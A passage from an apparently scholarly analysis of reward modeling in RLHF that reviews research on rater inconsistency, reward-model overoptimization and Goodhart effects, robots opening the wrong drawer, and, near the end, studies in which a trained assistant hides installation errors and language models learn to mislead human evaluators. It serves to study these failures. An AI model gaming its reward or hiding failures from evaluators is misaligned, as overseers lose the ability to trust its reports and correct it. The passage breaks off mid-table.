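If people form their valuations while answering, someone who rates the same AI answer twice may give it two very different scores. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for such cases in two public datasets. In the first, PRISM, people talked with chatbots and scored the answers on a 100-point scale. The second comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI was, from 0 to 100.

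Ghafouri and colleagues used a program that turns each prompt into a list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. For each person, they selected pairs of rated prompts with a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is a perfect match. They called a pair inconsistent if the person's two scores were at least 15 points apart. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

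### Rating the same thing twice

Some of these cases are hard to explain as reasonable changes of mind. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" three times and scored the answer 10, 50 and 100. Another read two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and rated one 100 for harm and the other 0.

But the overall rates include many pairs that people had good reason to score differently. In PRISM, the program compared only the prompts, and 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. In PluriHarms, four of the seven pairs of requests were similar but not equivalent. For example, one request asked how a school records grades, and the other asked what personal details it keeps. In about 106 of the 240 inconsistent cases, people gave the higher rating to the request that Ghafouri and colleagues considered more harmful.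 A stricter count in the same paper leaves 78 inconsistent cases out of 673, or 11.6%. In 47 of them, ratings of equivalent requests differed by more than 30 points, and in the other 31, the person rated the request considered less harmful more than 15 points higher.

Ghafouri and colleagues also sorted 44 PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the chatbot were the same. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, mostly because they could not imagine anyone having a real preference about a greeting or a plain fact. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences. For instance, one person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which a reader could see as either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like careless reading, and one like a real but unsettled view. These categories depend on the researchers' judgment of what people could plausibly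 care about, and a careless click can look like a non-attitude. The content was also familiar, so the results don't show how stable ratings of new kinds of outcome would be.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a more direct test. People compared pairs of answers to questions they had asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair used stored information about them. Three days later, ten people repeated 75 comparisons. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% when they had first called one answer much better, and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but these people were judging answers to their own questions, so they had more reason to hold a view than a hired evaluator would. If we ignore ties, 68% is the rate we would expect from people who pick their usual favorite four times out of five, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

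People may also fail to notice when someone changes their recorded choice. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and explain some of their choices. Four times per person, the page secretly displayed the rejected answer as the chosen one. In 91% of these 200 swaps, the participant did not object, and some praised details of the answer they had just rejected. People's explanations are therefore weak evidence of a settled preference. The experiment did not test whether participants would choose differently a second time.

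### Disagreement between people

Evaluators often disagree with each other, but this alone doesn't make their judgments unstable. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of answers. Their preferences conflicted in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Agreement was 0.27 and 0.39 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

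Zhang and colleagues then read samples of the disputed pairs to see why people disagreed. The length of the answers played a part in 38% of cases in one dataset and 44% in the other, compared with only 14% and 24% for factual mistakes and similar errors. Most disagreements therefore seem to reflect taste. Someone who always likes short answers will keep disagreeing with someone who always likes long ones, even though both preferences are stable.

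The PluriHarms ratings give some support to this view. Li and colleagues found that AI models predicted people's ratings better when adapted to the individual. This means that people's differences from the average were not just random error, though some of the improvement may come from learning that a particular person tends to give high ratings. Traits such as education and experience of online abuse accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, so a designer could not predict much about a person's judgments from her background.

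The irrelevance theorem doesn't require people to agree. The plant and the mine had different payoffs, and their contract recorded both. But a single reward model gives each answer only one score, which must reflect either one taste or a compromise that may suit nobody.

### How the question changes the answer

People with fixed payoffs may still express them differently depending on how they are asked. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with a simple delivery game. They taught every participant how the game awards points, then asked which of two short paths was better.

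There are at least two sensible ways to compare paths, by the points scored along each path or by the quality of the decisions. Suppose each move costs 1 point, each coin earns 1, and reaching the destination earns 50. One path collects two coins in three moves but leads away from the destination. Another makes three moves straight toward it. The first path scores −1 and the second −3, but the second shows better decisions. Most reward learning programs assume that people compare the points scored along each path.

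In the first experiment, 39 people saw each path's points, 43 saw how far each path fell short of the best possible play, and 42 saw neither figure. Nobody told them to use the figures, but the choices of both groups that saw one moved toward it. In the second experiment, groups of ten learned to calculate one of the two measures, and both groups' choices again moved toward the measure they had learned. When other groups learned a measure in one game and then judged paths in another, only those who had learned to count points showed a clear shift.

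The third experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. People asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" gave more weight to points than those asked "Which path do you prefer?", a small but statistically significant effect. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no significant effect. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to move people toward one measure significantly moved them toward another.

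Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see this as an opportunity, because designers can ask the question their program assumes people are answering. In most of their experiments, the shifted answers produced better reward functions. But they could check this only because they had set the payoffs themselves. A designer who doesn't know what people want can't tell whether a new question has clarified their preferences or distorted them.

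### Noise that averages out and bias that does not

Unstable ratings do little damage if the errors are random. Suppose answer A is worth 60 to people, answer B is worth 55, and a single rating is typically off by 20. The average of n ratings is typically off by 20/√n, which is 2 with 100 ratings and 0.2 with 10,000. With enough ratings, a designer can be almost certain that A is better.

Now suppose B is longer, and everyone adds 10 points for length without meaning to. B's average approaches 65, and after 10,000 ratings the designer is almost certain that B is better.

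Both patterns appear in the PluriHarms ratings of three pairs of requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equally harmful:

| Subject of both requests | Average rating, first version | Average rating, second version | People whose ratings differed by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

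Large individual differences were about equally common for the app and the reactor, but they almost canceled out for the app and lowered the average for the reactor by 15 points. A designer who used only one version of the reactor request would not have discovered this shift by hiring more raters. Some raters may have had a reason to judge the versions differently, since only the first mentioned ignoring alarms.

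Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could cause a similar bias. For example, contractors who spend their days labeling distressing material might all begin to favor more soothing answers. The paper offers no data on whether this happens, but it usefully points out that raters can produce a bias without influencing each other if the same conditions push each of them in the same direction.

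When people choose between answers instead of scoring them, random errors can also do harm because they shrink the estimated gap between the answers' scores, as in the earlier example of tired evaluators. If people guess more often about unfamiliar outcomes, a reward model will underestimate how much those outcomes matter compared with familiar ones.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inconsistency in PluriHarms is biased. The more inconsistent half of the raters gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. They report that removing inconsistent raters flips the majority label, harmful or not, for 18.6% of requests. However, according to their appendix, using only the more consistent half flips 17 of the 150 labels, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half flips 11 labels. The 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts. Labels also flip easily in this dataset because Li and colleagues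 deliberately chose many borderline requests and each simulated majority came from only five raters.

This analysis also measures inconsistency differently, by how much a person's ratings vary within a theme such as privacy, compared with a random selection of her ratings. Someone who firmly believes that some privacy requests are harmless and others dangerous could therefore count as inconsistent. The result shows that the choice of raters affects the labels, but not that the excluded raters had less stable views. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train reward models on the filtered ratings, so the effect on an AI system's behavior is unknown.

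### Whether better statistics would be enough

A defender of current methods could reply that statisticians already know how to deal with unreliable answers. They can collect more answers, estimate each person's reliability, and allow for questions that are especially hard. Ghafouri and colleagues call this the strongest version of the standard view.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests, standard reward models favored one answer about as decisively when people were divided as when they agreed. The researchers then trained models on every individual judgment and had them predict a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. These models were better at recognizing which pairs of answers would divide people, scoring 0.16 higher than the standard models on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

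Wu's experiments show that reward models can also tolerate a good deal of random error. Reversing 10% of the choices in a large dataset lowered a small model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. Reversing a random 30% changed about 20% of the model's preferences, but reversing the 30% of pairs with the closest scores changed about 40%. The 40% figure is a worst case, because people who are unsure about close pairs will still get some of them right. But the repeated comparisons in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* suggest that errors are most likely on close pairs.

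A richer model still can't recover information that nobody collected. Suppose 100 people each compare A and B once, and 80 choose A. Perhaps 80 people always prefer A and 20 always prefer B, or perhaps all 100 have the same weak preference and choose A four times out of five. In the first case, an AI should give different people different answers, while in the second it should give everyone the same answer with some caution. A designer can tell the cases apart by asking everyone again, because people would repeat their choice every time in the first case and only 68% of the time in the second.

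Comparing raters with each other won't reveal a bias they all share, such as overrating long answers, but varying the length while keeping the content the same might. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items would add $250 to a $5,000 project, so cost is not a good reason to skip checking entirely. Better statistics can therefore help, as the reply argues, provided that designers also repeat and reword their questions.

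### When the system changes what people want

Asking a person the same question repeatedly can show that their valuation has changed, but not which valuation an AI system should serve. This matters most when the system caused the change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, Bob values each showing at −100. Seeing one makes him a believer, and he then values each showing at 100.

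Suppose leaving Bob alone is worth 0 and the system shows him three conspiracy theories. If the system values each showing as Bob does at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so converting him scores higher than leaving him alone. The total is −300 under his original valuation and 300 under his final one.

Carroll and colleagues give two reasons to doubt that the original valuation is the safest one to use. If Bob was already a believer when the system learned his preferences, the system would have an incentive to keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind. And in an example they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man's greatest ambition is to become a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one.

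Using the final valuation has the opposite problem, because it lets the system justify any change that the person ends up approving of. Carroll and colleagues think the standard training of language models comes close to using the final valuation, since evaluators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded or flattered them.

They compare eight rules for deciding whose valuation counts, and find that each either rewards unwanted influence or makes the system too cautious. One of the cautious rules allows only behavior that every possible version of the person would like at least as much as inaction. This protects Bob, but it would also stop a tutor from teaching a pupil who hates mathematics and would come to love it. The numbers could be the same in both cases, so whether a change is welcome must depend on something else.

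Maskin's price rule has the same difficulty. In the earlier example, the buyer valued the good at 10, paid 7 and gained 2 after spending 1 on her input. If the seller spends 1 on persuading her that the same good is worth 13, the price rises to 10 and his payoff rises from 2 to 4. She still gains 2 by her new valuation, but she loses 1 by her old one. A welfare-neutral contract would have to treat the seller the same way if he had instead raised her valuation to 13 by improving the good.

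## What a reward model says about outcomes unlike any that were rated

Accurate, stable ratings can still fit more than one reward function, as the plant's ratings of coal did. Suppose an AI system writes reports, and a reward model scores each report by multiplying its number of charts by one weight and its number of sources by another, then adding the results. Evaluators have rated three reports, giving 2 to one with 1 chart and 1 source, 4 to one with 2 of each, and 6 to one with 3 of each. All three pairs of weights in the table fit these ratings perfectly.

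| Weights on charts and sources | 1 chart, 1 source | 2 charts, 2 sources | 3 charts, 3 sources | 10 charts, no sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 20 |
| 1 and 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 5 and −3 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 50 |

Nobody has rated a report like the one in the last column. The existing ratings don't determine whether it is worth 20, 10 or 50, because any two weights that add up to 2 fit them equally well. Weights of −1 and 3, for example, would give the new report a score of −10.

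One rating of a report with a single chart and no sources would separate the weight on charts from the weight on sources, because the rating would equal the weight on charts. A thousand more ratings of reports with equal numbers of charts and sources would leave both weights undetermined. To know which kind of report to rate, somebody would first have to notice that charts and sources had always appeared in equal numbers, and such patterns are harder to notice with a neural network, which responds to far more than two features.

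The reward model still returns a single number for the new report, and that number can depend on chance. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then trained five reward models from each, all on the same human comparisons. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on further comparisons of the same kind. The largest ones averaged 71.4% on summaries of Reddit posts, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they disagreed more than half the time.

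### Why training favors overrated outcomes

If a reward model overrates half of all new outcomes and underrates the other half by the same amount, its average error is zero, but training will still steer the policy toward the overrated half. With a weight of 5 on charts and −3 on sources, the system would add charts and drop sources until its reports looked nothing like the ones people had rated.

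A distribution shift is a difference between the outcomes in a model's training data and those it later has to score. Here, training the policy causes the shift. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a general pattern in which strong optimization moves a policy toward outcomes with few rated examples, where superficial features dominate the score. A new policy can also expose errors in the reward model, as in the Atari experiment where that model was frozen. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues) demonstrates such failures in other simulated tasks.

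Purely random errors would do less harm. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals an answer's true worth plus independent noise. If both follow a bell curve with an average of zero, an answer with score s is worth, on average,

s × Var(worth) / (Var(worth) + Var(noise)).

If the two variances are equal, an answer that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. The score is too high, but choosing higher-scoring answers still gives better ones on average. Quality falls as scores rise only if the relation between score and worth changes among the high-scoring answers, as it would if the report with 10 charts were really worth −10.

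### The formulas of 2022

Gao and colleagues measured such a fall. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model instead. Its score was the gold reward, the more trusted measure used to check results. They trained smaller reward models on its choices between pairs of answers, and the scores from these smaller models were the proxy reward, the measure used in training. They then optimized a language model against the proxy by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

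The gold reward first rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the original, the gold reward followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

The coefficient α reflects how quickly the gold reward rises at first, and β how strongly the proxy's errors lower it later. Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n sampling. Choosing from about 6 answers gives d = 1 and a gold reward of 0.75. Choosing from about 150 gives d = 2 and the maximum reward of 1. Choosing from about 22,000 gives d = 3 and a reward of 0.75, no better than choosing from 6.

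Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxy models and more comparisons reduced overoptimization, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. A designer can't calculate α and β for her own system without gold scores, and with enough of them she would need the proxy less.

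Optimizing an imperfect proxy reward lowers the true reward only in some cases. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, optimized such proxies in thousands of small simulated environments, and the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments. They explain the fall geometrically. At first, a policy can improve on both rewards. Once it reaches a limit of what the environment allows, it can raise the proxy further only by changing direction, and the new direction may lower the true reward. Such falls are less common when the two rewards are similar.

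### Rubrics, rewording and robots

The same rise and fall appears when an AI judge with a written rubric replaces the trained reward model. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained language models on medical and scientific questions, using scores from a cheap AI judge. Every 20 training steps, that judge and a stronger one that cost 20 times as much graded answers to a separate set of questions.

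On the medical questions, the largest model's gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its proxy score kept climbing to 72%. On the scientific questions, the gold score fell about 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. A constant bias in either judge couldn't make one score fall while the other rose, but a bias that changed along with the answers could. The answers from late in training support the stronger judge's scores, because they consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists, which met the rubric's requirements for structure but contained little information.

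How a reward model calculates its scores also affects what it makes of new outcomes. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs. An explicit reward model adds a scoring layer to a language model. An implicit one uses the language model's own probabilities and gives answer y to prompt x the score

β ln(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)),

where π₀(y|x) is the answer's probability before training and π(y|x) its probability afterward. Suppose training doubles the probability of the answer "The train leaves at noon". Its score rises by β ln 2, or about 0.69β. The answer "It departs at 12:00" means the same, but its probability may not change, or may even fall.

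Razin and colleagues trained both designs on the same comparisons, starting from six different language models, with three random seeds for each. They then tested them on answers similar to the training data, on paraphrased or translated answers, and on mathematics and programming. The explicit models were usually more accurate on reworded answers, while the implicit ones did as well or better in the new subjects. The two designs can therefore learn from the same judgments and still predict differently about new outcomes, and which one predicts better depends on how those outcomes differ from the rated ones.

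Implicit models can recognize good answers without learning to produce them, so difficulty producing answers need not make them worse at judging answers. Razin and colleagues tested this with Leike and colleagues' example of finding a round trip through every town. The implicit models distinguished valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, though they could not generate a single valid route.

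In robotics, training can make one kind of failure more common even while overall performance improves. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied reward models that score a robot's work from camera images in *CRITICHACK*. Their simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. At first it succeeded in 17.2% of attempts and opened the drawer above instead in 14.1%. Training on scores from a reward model called Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-drawer rate by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points and the wrong-drawer rate by only 1.6, an increase that could be due to chance.

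Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but only 54% of the time when the failure involved the wrong drawer. The overall figure was higher because most failures accomplished very little and were easy to recognize. A designer who watched the success rate would still have been satisfied.

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that limits drift:

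new probability ∝ old probability × exp(score / β).

Successes scored 0.64 on average, wrong-drawer failures 0.61 and all attempts 0.32, so the remaining failures must have averaged about 0.18. Suppose every attempt scored its group's average and β were 0.5. Successes would rise from 17% to 30% of attempts, and wrong-drawer failures from 14% to 23%. With weak optimization on a task like this one, an outcome therefore only has to score above average to become more common, even if the reward model ranks it below success.

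Luo and colleagues used this to predict failures before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a decoy. They used the untrained robot's attempts to predict which of three arrangements would lead it to stack the decoy more often. Training raised decoy stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two. The drawer result also held on a physical robot, where wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% of trials before training with Robometer to 24.2% afterward.

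They also found a fix. After each attempt, a program returned every object the instruction didn't mention to its original place in the simulation and made new images for Robometer to score instead. The robot then stopped stacking the decoy, and its success rate in that arrangement rose from 19% to 82%. But the designers had to know that moving other objects should earn no credit, and the prediction required someone to label wrong-object attempts. Both the fix and the prediction therefore depend on describing a kind of failure in advance, though in general terms, without naming every drawer and cube.

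### Limits on drift and ensembles

The most common remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Suppose a language model writes the chart-only report, with 10 charts, 1% of the time and the report with 3 charts and 3 sources 99% of the time, and the reward model scores them 50 and 6. By the formula above, training with β = 10 would raise the share of chart-only reports to 45%, while training with β = 40 would raise it to only 3%. The stronger penalty makes the increase smaller but doesn't reverse it, and it would have the same effect if the chart-only report really were worth 50.

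In Gao and colleagues' tests, penalizing drift had the same effect as stopping training early, and it didn't measurably improve the gold reward for a given amount of drift. They caution that this may depend on their settings. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the loss from using a proxy grows as the proxy's errors grow and as the penalty weakens. Luo and colleagues found that their robot had more wrong-drawer failures the further its policy moved, and they found no distance it could move before failures began to increase.

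Designers can also combine the scores of several reward models, which together are called an ensemble. Averaging the three models in the table would give the report with 10 charts a score of 26.7. If the true weights are 1 and 1, the correct score is 10, so the average is closer than the worst model's score of 50. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, when a system is trained on the average of n reward models, its shortfall from the ideal shrinks at a rate of n to the power −1/2, so halving the shortfall takes four times as many models.

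Averaging can't remove an error that all the models share. Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models and found them significantly more robust than single models, especially when the members had different pretraining. But every member still overrated some of the same things. Systems trained to write factual summaries made them too short, and systems trained to write good summaries made them too long. Assistants trained to be helpful overused formulaic layouts.

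### Pessimism about unfamiliar answers

A more cautious designer can lower the score wherever the reward models disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that several such rules are versions of one formula:

cautious score = −β ln(average of exp(−r/β)),

where r runs over the scores that the designer considers possible. A very large β gives the ordinary average, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score. For scores of 20, 10 and 50, a β of 10 gives about 17.7.

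Even the lowest of the three scores, 10, is higher than the 6 that evaluators gave the best report they saw. The most pessimistic version of the rule would therefore still lead the system to write reports with 10 charts and no sources. It would reject them only if one of the reward models had weights like −1 and 3. Hahami and colleagues note more generally that the cautious score is only as informative as the uncertainty estimate behind it, and that an ordinary reward model trained on comparisons provides no such estimate.

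In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) measured unfamiliarity directly by training a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on a language model's typical answers to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A large prediction error meant the answer was probably atypical, so they subtracted a penalty from its score. They also tried ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when each method chose from 512 candidates. MATH-500 contains harder mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard covers other kinds of reasoning.

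| Method of choosing | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest reward score | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward score minus penalty | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Most typical answer | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty helped on all three tests. But on the two that were unlike the network's training problems, the system did better without the reward model than with it. On BIG-Bench Hard, the combined method reached 18.5% with fewer candidates, then fell to 11.0% with more. These problems had definite answers, and the typical answer was often right. Choosing the typical answer works less well when the designer wants something better than the original model usually produces, or when an unusual situation requires an unusual response.

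### New labels and changing rubrics

Fresh labels address the cause of the problem because they can cover the outcomes the policy has begun to produce. Christiano and colleagues needed fresh labels in Pong. Luo and colleagues trained a success checker on attempts the simulator had labeled, and using it as the reward raised the success rate without raising wrong-drawer failures.

The main limit is the effort required, since one training run for the drawer task involved 5,040 attempts. Labels also have to cover the right cases, as the reports with equal numbers of charts and sources showed. If evaluators rate only a sample of each new batch, they may miss a rare but highly overrated outcome until training has made it common. Asking people for more ratings after deployment would cover more cases.

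Yang and colleagues tried a method for rubrics that takes less compute. At every training step, their program ignored a random 30% or 50% of the criteria, so that no trick for satisfying one criterion would be rewarded every time. Ignoring half the criteria raised the largest model's average gold score late in training by 2 points on medical questions and 7 on scientific ones. The results improved further when the program ignored similar criteria together, so that a near-duplicate couldn't keep rewarding the same trick.

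Most of the gain came from a slower decline. On the scientific questions, the gold score fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 without it, and the peaks were similar. On the medical questions, a dropout rate of 60% did slightly worse than no dropout, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered every aspect of quality. Dropout also can't help with a quality missing from the rubric, since it only varies which of the written criteria count.

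### The case for optimism

The chart example may be too pessimistic, because its program has only three ratings to learn from. Real reward models usually start as language models, which may already have useful concepts, as Leike and colleagues suggested. For example, a model that has already learned that reports need sources could rule out weights of 5 and −3 before anyone rates a report.

Some of the best evidence for this comes from an experiment that made reward models worse. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, Puri and Prakash (2026) first tested a leading reward model on 799 pairs of answers, each with one piece of sound advice and one that was plausible but harmful. The model preferred the sound advice every time, across eight areas that included medicine, law and home repair. Its makers had trained it on 26 million comparisons, so its training data may already have covered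 much of this advice.

Puri and Prakash then trained the reward model on 1,000 more pairs from one area, with the harmful answer marked as better. After training on medical advice, it preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from the other seven areas. After training on financial advice, the figure was 97%. The training pairs contained nothing about home repair, so the model must have had some general representation of harmful advice that connected these areas. When they instead trained it to prefer the politer of two sound medical answers, it chose harmful advice in only 9.5% of the test pairs.

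Broad concepts can therefore carry over to new cases, as the optimists hope, but they can do so with the wrong sign. The problem would barely have shown on a standard benchmark, where the altered reward models lost only about 5 points out of 84. The concept carried over less well to open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world, where the altered models preferred harmful answers in only 17% and 37% of pairs.

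Ordinary training may also weaken useful concepts. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a small reward model on human comparisons, used it to label more comparisons, and trained a larger model on those labels. The larger model often outperformed the smaller one on new examples from the same dataset, but did so much less reliably on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness.

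Le and colleagues then added a penalty for moving away from the original language model's internal representations. In one case, the penalty raised the larger model's lead over its teacher on an unfamiliar dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. The method was best or tied for best in 41 of 60 comparisons, which suggests that pretraining supplies concepts worth preserving. But in another case, the larger model was still 2.6 points less accurate than its teacher.

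A reward model that predicts general preferences well may still fail to predict what a particular person wants. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models on answers written in different styles for users with different preferences. The best model picked the right answer only 49% of the time.

We therefore have the most reason to trust a reward model on a new outcome when the outcome is an unfamiliar example of something people have often written about, such as bad advice. We have less reason to trust it when the right judgment depends on a detail, such as which drawer the instruction named. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to attempts that opened the middle one.

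### Whether a reward model can be the deciphering key

For outcomes that nobody has rated, a reward model would have to predict the deciphering key, which is the theorem's link between payoffs and actions. This can fail even when every rating is correct, as the example of the report with 10 charts shows. Many keys fit the ratings, but the parties need the one that is also correct for the new report.

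A scoring error in a reward model does more damage than its size suggests, because a system that selects the highest-scored option will select an overrated one on the strength of its inflated score. Unless someone catches the error, training strengthens whatever behavior it rewards.

The theorem requires amounts as well as rankings. Puri and Prakash's harmless training on politeness left most of the rankings correct but reduced the average gap between sound and harmful advice from 37 to 3. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this lowers the probability that the sound advice is preferred from near certainty to about 95%. A reward model can therefore be accurate enough to choose between two new answers but not to measure how much better one of them is.

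Reward models can reasonably assign payoffs to outcomes unlike any that were rated when ratings or pretraining have already separated the features that matter, and when optimization isn't strong enough to find the remaining errors. It is hard to know when these conditions hold. Accuracy on familiar outcomes doesn't show that they do, as the results from the 25 reward models demonstrated. Disagreement within an ensemble reveals some errors, but not those that every member shares.

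A pessimistic system could value anything unfamiliar at no more than the contract's fallback, such as no trade. This would prevent many bad surprises, but the system would also reject new options that people would have liked, just as the cautious robot would avoid a pot of gold along with the lava. The plant and the mine avoid this loss by waiting until they can examine the coal.

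## Outcomes that evaluators cannot understand

Someone who has never owned a folding phone can use one for a week and say how much she likes it. A week of taking a new vitamin pill tells her much less, because she can't see whether the pill contains what the label promises. Jan Leike, who has worked on reward modeling at DeepMind and OpenAI, writes in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that shoppers can easily compare phones, but that evaluating a food supplement takes expensive laboratory equipment, and low-quality products often flood markets like the one for supplements.

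The phone is a novel outcome for her, while the pill is an incomprehensible one, because she can't perceive what matters about it even when she holds it. Waiting until the outcome exists helps her evaluate the phone but not the pill. Maskin and Tirole's parties can wait until date 2 because both then learn the state. But an evaluator may never learn what an incomprehensible outcome really is, so she can only rate how it looks.

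### Rewarding what looks good

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study evaluators who see only part of what an AI system does. In their model, a course of events s produces an observation O(s), such as a log file. The evaluator sees the log and forms a belief B, which gives each possible course of events a probability. She then judges the log by the average value of the events that could have produced it. With unlimited comparisons, standard training therefore teaches the system to maximize

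G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where G(s′) is the true value of s′. The evaluator in this model is honest and has stable values for every course of events. She just doesn't know which one occurred.

Their main example is an AI assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose an installation succeeds half the time, and a success is worth 10 to the user. A failure is worth −6 if she sees the error and −10 if she doesn't, because then she won't know to fix it. Not trying is worth 0. The log shows every success, but it is empty if the assistant didn't try or hid a failure. When the evaluator sees an empty log, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the assistant hid a failure, so she values the log at 0.2 × (−10) = −2.

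| What the assistant does | True average value | Average value to the evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't try | 0 | −2 |
| Tries and shows errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−6) = 2 | 2 |
| Tries and hides errors | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2) = 4 |

Training on her judgments teaches the assistant to hide errors. A more suspicious evaluator would prevent this. If she thought there was more than a 60% chance of a hidden failure when the log was empty, she would value an empty log below −6 and prefer an honest error message.

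Lang and colleagues call this behavior deceptive inflation, because the system looks better by making the evaluator overestimate its performance more. An overly suspicious evaluator can cause the opposite problem, which they call overjustification. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends her whole weekly hour with her adviser proving how hard she worked, leaving no time to plan what to do next. They prove that if the events fully determine what the evaluator sees, a policy that looks best but isn't must show at least one of these faults when compared with a truly best policy that doesn't look best.

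A designer who models the evaluator's beliefs to correct for her limited view may still be unable to determine her values, even if the model is perfect. In the example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant was set to hide errors. If she thinks the two cases are equally likely, the designer can infer from her choices only that they are worth 10 on average. Values of 10 and 10 fit, but so do 30 for a success with hiding and −10 for one without. A system that learned the second pair would value hiding errors at 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × (−10) = 10 and showing them at 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × (−6) = −8. In four small simulated tests, Lang and colleagues found that modeling the evaluator's beliefs led to the best behavior three times, though they attributed one of those successes to luck.

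An ideal reasoner who knew the system's policy exactly would know that every empty log hid a failure, and would value such a log at −10. Her knowledge is close to the foresight that the irrelevance theorem requires, but nobody knows a system that well while it is still learning.

### Evaluators whom training misled

Even when nothing is hidden, an evaluator can also lack the time or skill to understand an outcome. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with two small language models. One answered questions about long passages by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. Thirty-five evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The other model wrote programs. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program, and they could run it and write their own tests.

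Wen and colleagues trained the first model in two ways, one with a reward model built from human judgments on the same task and the other with a reward model built from general preferences between chatbot answers. They rewarded the second model for passing a problem's two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people check programs with about two simple tests. The table compares evaluators' judgments of the models' outputs before and after the models were trained. A false positive is a wrong output that an evaluator accepted.

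| Task and reward | Rise in approval, percentage points | Evaluators' error rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
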